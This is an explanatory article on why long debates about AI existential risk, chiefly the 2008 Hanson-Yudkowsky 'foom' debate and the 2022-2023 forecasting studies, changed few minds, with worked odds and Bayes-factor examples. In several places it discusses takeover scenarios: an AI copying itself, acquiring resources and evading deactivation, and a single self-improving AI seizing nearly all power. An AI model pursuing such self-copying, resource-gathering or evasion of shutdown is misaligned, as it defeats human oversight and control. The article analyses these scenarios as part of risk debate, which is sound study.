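# Long debates about AI risk that changed few minds, and what they show about sharing reasons

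## What it means for a debate to pass on reasons

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether machines more capable than people could cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, forecasters and writers have argued about it in public since the 2000s. Several times they have argued at length and in good faith, over weeks or months, and most of them finished close to where they started. Which reasons each side took in from the other, and what difference those reasons made, is a separate question from who is right about the risk.

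The participants fall into two broad camps. Concerned people put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century high, often at 10% or more. They argue that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to give a very capable system goals that reliably fit human ones (the alignment problem), that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help a system achieve almost any goal, and that competing developers are tempted to hurry. Skeptical people put the chance low, often under 1%. They answer that extinction by 2100 would take many separate failures in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real-life examples deserves little weight. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected these arguments from 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Their study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents restate each other's views and agree in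 advance what evidence would move them. When it began in 2023, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. "Skeptic" is a relative term here, and one skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Reasons that travel and reasons that stay put

In the transmission of a reason, a speaker's ground for a belief becomes available to a hearer with comparable force. Suppose Ana is about to hire a builder and her neighbor advises against it. He shows her invoices from three earlier customers, each for about double the builder's estimate. Ana can read an invoice as well as he can, so she now has the same ground for distrust. The invoices are a shareable reason, one that a speaker can put into words or show so that a competent hearer can weigh it.

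Now take away the invoices. The neighbor has dealt with forty builders over the years, and something in the way this one talked about the roof put him off. Pressed to say what, he can't. Ana may still take his advice, and sensibly, but she takes it as testimony: she believes that the builder is a bad bet on her neighbor's word. What she has gained is a fact about her neighbor, that a man of good judgment distrusts the builder. Whatever he noticed about the roof is still his alone. If a cousin with just as much experience likes the builder, Ana has nothing with which to decide between them. (Philosophers disagree about whether understanding, as opposed to plain belief, can ever pass from one person to another in this way.)

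Even the invoices count against the builder only if the customers didn't ask for a bigger kitchen halfway through. A tacit premise is an assumption like this one, which an argument needs but its author does not state and may not be able to state. Large disputes probably contain many. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, lists "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" among the possible causes of the standstill in 2023. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

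Whether the customers changed their orders is a crux for Ana, meaning that the answer would change her view of the main dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues used the word more narrowly, weighting the size of the change by its probability. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a question for which this weighting matters: whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A yes would have raised the skeptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought a yes was only about 1% likely, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

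### Odds and Bayes factors

Odds make it easier to see how much work an argument has to do. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1:99, one chance for and ninety-nine against, and 25% is 1:3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a factor of 1 and gives no one a reason to change their confidence in the claim.

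In an invented example, a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Their odds are 1:99 and 1:3, which differ by a factor of 33. The concerned person presents his case, and the skeptic accepts that his arguments should multiply her odds by 10. Her odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. She has given his arguments a lot of weight and applied them correctly, though an onlooker who hears "9%" and "25%" at the end might think he had failed to convey them. The 2023 medians were further apart, at 0.1% and 25%. Their odds, 1:999 and 1:3, differ by a factor of 333, and a factor of 10 raises 0.1% only to about 1%.

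Two parties converge when the distance between their stated beliefs shrinks, but how much they seem to converge can depend on the scale. Percentage points understate changes near zero compared with odds. If the invented skeptic rises from 1% to 9% while the concerned person stays at 25%, the gap shrinks by 8 percentage points and the ratio of their odds falls from 33 to about 3.4. If the concerned person instead drops from 25% to 17% while the skeptic stays at 1%, the gap shrinks by the same 8 points, but the ratio falls only to about 20.

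A Bayes factor also applies only once. If the skeptic read the same argument years ago, her 1% already reflects it, and an eloquent restatement should not change her estimate.

### Four ways to stay unmoved

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked back on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which four months of discussion barely shifted either side. They remark that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents weighing the evidence methodically, and they lean toward the explanation that people searched for confirmation of what they already thought. Robert Aumann showed that rational Bayesians with identical priors (the same beliefs before seeing any evidence) must reach the same estimate once their estimates are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*,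 a paper on group decisions, presents this result along with the usual doubt about it, that real people have no reason to start from identical priors. So persistent disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone is irrational. A hearer's estimate can stay the same because she never received the reason, because she received it and judged it weak, because her prior view outweighed it, or because she changed her mind but kept stating the old number.

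A listener who never received a speaker's reason cannot restate it in terms he would accept, and she will go wrong when asked to apply it to a case he hasn't covered. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the first of these abilities by asking participants for the best three arguments on each side and comparing the lists. The lists matched well, except for one omission that a reader of the institute's summary spotted. The concerned group held that *survival* also requires many things to go right, and the skeptics' version of the concerned case left this out. The report quotes only one concerned participant on this point, so the gap may be small. A harder objection is that someone can summarize an argument well and still understand it poorly, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach.

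A hearer can also understand an argument perfectly and still find it weak. She may have found a bad step, which she can point out so the speaker can reply. Or she may distrust that whole type of argument, as many of the skeptics in 2023 distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps. In that case she gives the argument a low Bayes factor. If clever people could produce an equally persuasive case for catastrophe 90% of the time when catastrophe was coming and 60% of the time when it was not, the factor would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should then move to about 1.5%, however well she understood the argument.

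Someone who finds an argument weak looks much like someone who finds it strong but started with a low estimate, because both can follow the argument and still give a low number. To tell which is true of a particular person, we can ask what probability she would give after hearing the argument if she had started at even odds. If she says 60%, the argument multiplies her odds by only 1.5, so she finds it weak. If she says 91%, it multiplies them by about 10, and her final number is low because her starting estimate was low. The remaining dispute is then about where that starting estimate came from, and more arguments of the same kind are a slow way to settle it.

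The remaining possibility is that someone changes his mind but doesn't say so. Someone who has defended a position under his own name for a decade has something to lose by publicly revising it. Signs of a hidden change would be a different answer in an anonymous survey, bets or career choices that don't fit his stated estimate, or a public shift some years later, when he has less to lose. Rosenberg and colleagues gave their participants aliases in the published report, which left them with less to lose, though they still met one another on video calls.

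A shift in estimates needs to be interpreted as carefully as the lack of one. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 study, and three of the six credited the way policymakers and the public had responded to AI after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that spring. Those three moved closer to the skeptics without any reason having passed between the camps. Adversarial collaborations in general don't usually produce a plain change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and some 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

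### What a probability of catastrophe expresses

A stated probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief that a particular event will happen by a particular date. In the 2023 study, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1%, ten times their 0.1% for existential catastrophe, and the concerned median was 32%. The skeptics' 0.1% is therefore not a forecast that AI will do no great harm.

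The number is also not a frequency, because there are no past cases to count, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the 2022 tournament, reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so track records on nearer questions are not a substitute.

A single probability doesn't show how much an expert thinks she knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of a star is 1/3. But you know that only 1/6 of all the sides have a star, and as many as 4/6 could have one. Lohn proposes that experts likewise divide their confidence into three parts that sum to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty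 that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both say "25%", even though the first thinks she has the whole picture and the second has almost no evidence either way.

Two people who state the same probability can hear the same reason and properly end up far apart. Suppose both experts hear a new, independent source that supports "no catastrophe" with a weight of 0.5 and is otherwise uninformative. Under Dempster's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining evidence, the well-informed expert falls from 25% to about 14%, and the ignorant one falls to about 0.1%.

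Lohn also shows that the two camps of 2023 could in principle have had identical evidence *for* catastrophe and differed only in their evidence against it and in their ignorance. Nobody asked them, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest that they differed on the evidence for catastrophe as well. He concedes that the three-part figures would be guesses too.

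### The main exchanges

The longest exchanges differ in ways that help tell the four explanations apart. Named participants have reputations to protect. Payment gets participants to spend more time, and it can reward persuasion directly. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in 2008 on a blog they shared. In 2021 Yudkowsky held written discussions with three AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The 2022 tournament brought together specialists in particular risks and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on questions that resolve within a few years). Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded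 things other than predicting extinction, including arguments that persuaded other participants.

| Date | Main participants | Named or anonymous | Paid or unpaid | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Named | No payment reported | Blog posts, most of them in November and December |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky in turn with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah | Named | No payment reported | Written chat sessions in the later part of the year |
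| 2022 | 169 forecasters, about half superforecasters and half specialists | Mostly anonymous | Paid | June to October; organizers asked for at least 3 hours a week |
| 2023 | 11 skeptical and 11 concerned participants | Anonymous (aliases) | Paid by the hour, for up to 10 hours a week | April and May; 25 to 100 hours each |

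## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, an event called an intelligence explosion, or "foom". Hanson thought this very unlikely. They took turns posting into December and also argued in the comments. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later collected 55 of the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Two of these posts date from June 2008. Three are by guests, two by Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, and one by the economist James Miller.

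Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about disagreement itself for years. In May 2001, in a mailing-list thread called *How You Do Not Tell the Truth*, Hanson maintained that anyone who prefers his own opinion to someone else's must assume that he is the more "meta-rational" of the two. Yudkowsky replied that being better informed, or a better thinker, would be enough. Cowen and Hanson (2004) thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgments of *Are Disagreements Honest?* Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's theorem, and Yudkowsky in particular treated their continuing disagreement as a sign that one of them was making a mistake. They therefore probably had a stronger motive to settle than most debaters do.

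They also agreed on a lot at the start. In "Setting the Stage", on November 18, Hanson wrote that he thought they both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact, thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, and believed some people should already be working on making it "friendly". Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 11 would move someone from 1% to 10% (odds of 1:99 to 1:9), but the gap may have been wider because these figures are limits. Both figures are Hanson's, though Yudkowsky did not correct the one attributed to him when he replied.

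### Hanson: growth jumps, and the gains leak

Hanson began with the long history of growth. He estimated that the world's capability, measured in population and use of resources, has mostly grown at a steady exponential rate. That rate has jumped only a few times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the spacing and size of these jumps, he inferred that another was likely within a century or so. The world economy might then double every week to month, compared with every sixteen years in 2008, by Yudkowsky's estimate. This was a radical forecast by ordinary standards, and Hanson denied only that one machine or one team would keep the gains.

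Hanson illustrated his doubts with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

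The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to the UberTool idea in 1962, when he proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

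Hanson argued that gains are more unequal when an innovation spreads less easily. The first form of life eliminated every trace of its rivals, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because useful genetic information hardly crosses between species. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbors, so their leads were much smaller. Hanson expected this to continue. He also guessed that the first machine intelligences would be emulations (software copies of particular human brains), which trend projections put two to six decades away. He couldn't see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He thought it might make trillions of dollars, and its home country might at most dominate the world as Britain once did.

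### Yudkowsky: improving the thing that improves

Yudkowsky's basic quantity was optimization power rather than population or output. Optimization power is the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly produce something that can't travel, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of optimizing. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes.

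In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", one of the June posts, Yudkowsky distinguished a process from the things it improves. Evolution can produce a better cat, but the cat doesn't improve evolution. Engineers produce better machines, but their brains still have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. In rare cases a product has improved the process that made it, as sex did in evolution and as writing and science did in human history, and later progress was faster. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could redesign itself would do this continually.

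Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of feedback with a wheelbarrow. If it is pushed at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. To show how much depends on the strength of the feedback, he used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. At *k* = 0.9994 the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, it doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, so it grew by a factor of about 16,000. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI's progress would be less smooth, because it has to invent a new improvement each time. But he expected a similar threshold, with almost nothing happening below it and runaway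 self-improvement, or "foom", above it.

An obvious worry is that the improvements get harder to find, which would weaken the feedback. Yudkowsky replied that in human evolution, roughly constant selection pressure had needed only a few million years to turn an ape's brain into one that can build a technological civilization. The change in the brain was modest. By his figures, chimpanzees have a quarter of our brain volume and share 95% of our DNA, yet four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. He also put great weight on insight. A single piece of abstract knowledge, such as calculus, makes a range of problems easier to solve, so a few deep ideas about how to build a mind might achieve what Hanson expected to take thousands of small ones.

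Yudkowsky kept his predictions about speed deliberately loose, saying that things ought to speed up but not by how much. When Hanson summed up his view as a takeover "within a few weeks", Yudkowsky did not object to the figure, only to the idea that a week is short, since a two-gigahertz processor gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in that time. He was definite about concentration. He thought one AI could take nearly everything, and that an economy of AIs trading their improvements was unlikely.

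Yudkowsky thought that how quickly a project's output becomes its own input explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), tried to make the difference precise. If writing takes up 2% of research time, a perfect word processor saves 2% at most. If the thinking that an AI would take over makes up 90%, a perfect AI would make research ten times faster, or more if it could also speed up the remaining 10%. Häggström, who leaned somewhat toward Yudkowsky overall, was not sure that this answered Hanson conclusively.

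### Replies that missed

In his June reply, "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He took it to imply that the biggest jumps in growth should come with new optimizing processes, such as natural selection or human culture, and the next biggest with improvements to those processes, such as sex or science. He found that the record didn't fit well. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two were such improvements and none was a new process. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts, although the theory implied that only the first change should have been enormous. Yudkowsky's scheme also favored writing over farming, but writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help much with crops.

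Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone would try this. He had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, and he thought population was a poor measure of that. If a new breed of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy, the same supply of prey may support fewer wolves, even though evolution has just produced an improvement. Hanson asked why, if changes in how new designs are produced had not caused past speedups in growth, anyone should fear that the next one would. He was assuming that the effects described by a theory about growth must be visible in growth data. Yudkowsky did not accept this, because he saw growth as the result of a long and messy chain of causes. They narrowed their disagreement a little when Yudkowsky explained that many innovations had mattered enormously without improving the process that produces new designs.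 Hanson, whose objection to a sudden takeover did not depend on this point, proposed that they agree on it.

In another exchange, the two sides could not agree on what an emulation costs. Shulman accepted Hanson's scenario of emulated workers and argued that it too could end in a runaway lead. Let *s* be the research done so far, *h* the project's computing hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research makes the software more efficient. Then

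rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, for example, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. The first project whose emulated engineers cost less than human ones could put millions of emulated engineers to work improving the emulations.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent other firms would have paid for them, so they cost it the same market price as anyone else, and its rivals can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", and admitted that he couldn't see the connection even after Hanson had pointed it out. Shulman replied that he understood the economics. In his scenario, only the leader would know how to make cheap emulations,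 and it would keep the secret instead of selling, or a government would seize the technology. Hanson's argument depends on rivals being able to rent what the leader has, and Shulman had assumed they couldn't.

Miller's comments help show where the disagreement lay, because he agreed with Hanson about finance but not about war. He thought a lagging firm with good prospects could raise all the money it needed. But when Hanson said that some of Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible, Miller said yes. He argued that war is rare today mostly because it doesn't pay, and that emulations might change that. Hanson and Miller were both economists, but their shared training had evidently not been enough to make them agree about how a leader would behave.

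The shortest exchange bore most directly on concentration. Hanson granted that early humans had kept their advantage over chimpanzees because it couldn't spread to another species, and he asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading. Yudkowsky found it "entirely obvious" that a human can't take an AI's improved mental algorithm and install it in his own head. Hanson had meant other AIs, and he asked again why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest. His question is a good one if there are many AIs at a similar level. Yudkowsky was picturing one AI so far ahead that no other could copy it, but whether any AI would get that far ahead was the question they were supposed to be debating.

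### Hanson's demand for tested ideas

Hanson's preference for widely tested abstractions was behind several of these misses. By an abstraction he meant a way of looking at something that keeps some features and drops others. For example, the cost of transporting a hammer depends on its weight and volume, while its appeal as a wall decoration depends on its texture and color. Thousands of researchers had vetted the abstractions of growth economics over decades on many different cases. Yudkowsky had worked out "optimization" and its levels largely for himself, and few others had adopted them, so Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show why anyone should rely on them.

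Yudkowsky answered that abstractions have to come from somewhere. Putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI on one list already assumes that they are alike in the way that matters, which nearly settles the question. He distinguished two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. You can note that it has killed other people, or you can work out from his biochemistry what it will do to his nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. For something as new as a self-improving AI, he thought only the second way was useful, and only for rough conclusions. Hanson replied that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always have to understand it using concepts from older things. He had meant his list of hammers to show that there are many ways to reason besides drawing analogies and modeling causes. He asked, "have I completely failed to communicate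 here?" when Yudkowsky went on discussing only those two.

Hanson's rule of giving arguments from untested concepts a low Bayes factor is reasonable, because most new theories of history are wrong. But his alternative was less well tested than it sounded. Researchers had tested the economic concepts on human economies, but his forecast applied them to a world of artificial minds, based on three or four past jumps. Häggström thought the data set was too small and wanted more explanation of why the pattern should continue. He also had doubts about Yudkowsky's side. In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagined a skeptic who has watched the universe for billions of years and scoffs at the idea that the new human brains will achieve anything important. Häggström enjoyed it, but it reminded him of the cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too.

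In December Yudkowsky came up with a way to check whether the rule was doing the work Hanson claimed for it. He had sketched a simple model of researchers who run on the computers they design. With human researchers, he supposed, computing power *y* grows exponentially with time, as *eᵗ*. If the researchers themselves speed up along with the computers, he replaced time with *y* in the growth rate:

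d*y*/d*t* = *eʸ*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

This goes to infinity as *t* reaches the constant *C*, although Yudkowsky trusted it only for as long as computing would have kept growing exponentially anyway. He compared it with a growth model that Hanson had published for an economy with machine intelligence. Nobody had used either model before or observed the world it described, and he thought most economists would balk at both. If Hanson accepted one and dismissed the other as untested, lack of testing could not be his real reason. This was a fair challenge to how Hanson applied his rule, but it did not affect his argument about leaks, which rested on Engelbart, farming and industry rather than on the growth model.

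### Who could restate whose argument

After waiting for Yudkowsky to set out his main argument, Hanson wrote a version of it in "AI Go Foom" and asked whether it was close enough. In Hanson's version, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, whereas people can barely alter their brains. The machine therefore improves itself faster as it gets smarter, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky neither accepted nor corrected this version. He gave a different argument, about fitting curves to the history of optimization and then turning them back on themselves, and apologized for being rushed. He added that Hanson seemed to expect to know what he would say next, and was wrong.

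Part of the trouble was that they wanted to argue in different orders. Yudkowsky wanted to present his premises one at a time and settle each disagreement as it came up, because he feared that starting from the conclusion would invite rationalization. Hanson wanted to hear the main claim first so he could tell which premises mattered. After several posts on the history of life, he suggested a pause until Yudkowsky felt ready to make his key argument.

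If Häggström is right, an outsider did better. According to the LessWrong Wiki's page on the debate, Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of Yudkowsky's institute, asked the writer Kaj Sotala in 2012 for a summary and analysis. The final version, which also covers a 2011 rematch held in person, takes up 56 pages of the book. Häggström called it competent and fair but thought it added very little to the posts. A careful reader could evidently follow what both men had written, so anything still missing was more likely something they had not written.

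### The posts about the disagreement

Yudkowsky suspected the same thing. In "Is That Your True Rejection?", on December 6, he argued that the objection people state is often not the one that keeps them from agreeing. Critics told him to get a doctorate before expecting anyone to listen, but he doubted that they would believe him if he did. He thought that lasting disagreements probably come from sources that are hard to expose, such as intuitions people can't easily put into words, professional habits, or emotional attachment to the conclusion.

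Two days later, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to identify his own reasons for disagreeing. He described exhausting himself on a walk by asking how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail, and why he believed his answer. He could not see how Hanson might have done any of this work for him. He thought the importance of looking inside a mind had not gotten through to Hanson. Hanson's forecasts seemed to him full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people and merely cost less. Nobody in them made a brain bigger, redesigned it or ran it faster. If Hanson rejected every argument about the effects of such changes because experience had not vetted it, Yudkowsky had little left to say. He wrote that he felt burned by the conversation and thought Hanson did too, and he doubted that they would finish it.

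Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", on December 10. He wrote that two rationalists who argue will in practice mostly trade arguments about the topic itself, and that at most each will try to convince the other that he has already taken the other's arguments into account. This fairly describes the previous month of debate. Neither man could show that he had accounted for the other's arguments, and each had caught the other misreading him.

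In "What Core Argument?", Hanson complained that he had been waiting for an argument and had found very little. He estimated that a foom required an AI to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would expect. He thought feedback between two quantities proved nothing, because real economies are full of such loops and still usually grow at a steady rate. Yudkowsky's case against diminishing returns relied heavily on an argument from chimpanzee and human brains. Hanson wrote that he had yet to comprehend this argument, so his disagreement on this point, at least, did not come from judging the argument weak.

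Yudkowsky replied with "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions that he disliked having to write without the justifications. He still expected that an AI past a certain point would improve itself very rapidly, and that by default it would not be friendly. But he loosened his claim about speed, writing that his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years rather than a week. Neither man reported a new estimate of the probability of a foom.

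Hanson and Yudkowsky eventually named nearly the same crux. Hanson suspected that everything depended on how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people or machines can find new insights about it. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled an AI's ability would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was still nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky had considered much the same question on his walk. Hanson's answer drew partly on nine years as a computer researcher, which had led him to expect the remaining problems "to be very hard to crack", while Yudkowsky's came from a career spent trying to imagine minds unlike ours. Each could tell the other his impression, but neither found a way to convey the experience behind it.

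## How both sides read the evidence that came after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person for ninety minutes on June 29, 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had, and Hanson opposed it. Yudkowsky called it "really quite embarrassing" that two people who knew Aumann's theorem still disagreed. Most of the evidence they used was older than their 2008 posts, but they found their main point of disagreement much faster than they had in the posts.

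### Architecture or content

Hanson framed the disagreement as a choice between architecture, the overall design that lets a mind learn, and content, its stock of particular knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better-placed subways and pipes, but hardly anyone would move there, because cities are good when many people are already there doing many specific things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine designed to do a job. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his harder arguments to quantify. It came from a sense he had built up by reading cognitive science.

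Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the example of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as we do, yet they don't outdo us in any branch of science by knowing more about it. Hanson suspected that chimpanzees' main handicap in human society was that nobody had domesticated them. He thought humans had pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture. Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, an ape who picked up remarkable skills by watching researchers teach his mother but did not become a scientist.

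Two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat came closer to testing Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Eurisko had an elegant design and could modify itself, but its improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and he went on to build Cyc, which relied on a very large store of knowledge. Hanson took Eurisko as evidence that a good architecture can only get so far without knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had been given the knowledge and had not taken off either, so Hanson's view was becoming "incrementally more and more falsified". Hanson replied that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. Each man cited the program that seemed to count against the other's theory, but neither failure could strongly favor one theory over the other, because both allowed for a program to fail by having too little of what the theory said it needed.

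Hanson also argued that computers had existed for decades without greatly changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky said that those computers had been running spreadsheets, so their effect on growth was no evidence about a machine that ran whatever the brain runs, a million times faster. At that speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds.

Partway through, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between the claim that no mind far beyond ours could appear quickly and the claim that such minds would appear in many places at once. Hanson's answers suggest that he mostly meant the second. He had "no doubt" that a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, but he disputed that one team could build it alone. An audience member then got them to agree that, all else being equal, a faster climb from well below human ability to well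 above it makes it more likely that one project will pull ahead.

Both men also gave some ground. Hanson volunteered a scenario that fit Yudkowsky's fears. Because a brain emulation that is almost right is useless, emulations would go suddenly from useless to as good as a person when the last piece fell into place. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point. Yudkowsky had been defending Shulman's argument that a team whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. He recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less productive ones took ten years to go out of business. He conceded the point "in real life", though only because markets are inefficient.

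Four days later Hanson published a summary, "Debating Yudkowsky". In his version of Yudkowsky's case, a team discovers a powerful insight about how to build a thinking machine, one that human brains can't use. Its AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams together, and rebuilds itself around each one. After a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world. This closely follows what Yudkowsky had said on stage, and it is more specific than Hanson's 2008 version. Hanson then listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting such insights and answered each one. An inability to restate the argument was probably not what kept Hanson from agreeing in 2011.

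Hanson thought that such insights were rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers had told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. His one recent example was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. He credited recent successes of this kind to cheaper hardware and better ways of combining many small contributions. He also set aside silicon's advantages over brain tissue, because every competing team would have them.

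### Yudkowsky's premises, written down

In 2008 Hanson complained that he was still waiting for the core argument. Yudkowsky (2013) supplied much of it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the key quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself. He labeled this return *k*, reusing the symbol from his reactor example, and described three cases.

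If *k* is below 1, progress fizzles out. Suppose an AI that puts in *w* units of work gets back only log(*w*), because good ideas become exponentially harder to find. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, it gains about 6.91. Adding that gain to its effort raises the return only to about 6.915, and the return then stays at that level. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth is exponential, but no single AI matters much because most improvements to AI come from the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the gains can be reinvested quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, there is an intelligence explosion.

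The historical evidence Yudkowsky collected points in several directions. In chess, exponential growth in computing power produces only a steady increase in how far ahead a program can look and in its rating. Yet Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of about 3,200 with roughly a fifth of the computing power that IBM's Deep Blue had used to reach about 2,700, so better software had made up for a lot of hardware. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. His most favorable case was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the step before it, so improving a brain had apparently not become drastically harder. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all of these cases, and that forecasters should look for the causes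 of the different curves.

Yudkowsky now called his objection to Hanson's method the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas had pointed out that a long-observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once policymakers tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend is safe to extend only while its causes stay the same. Human brains of essentially one design had produced all the technological progress in known history, so he saw no reason to expect the growth trends of the farming and industrial eras to continue if the brains changed.

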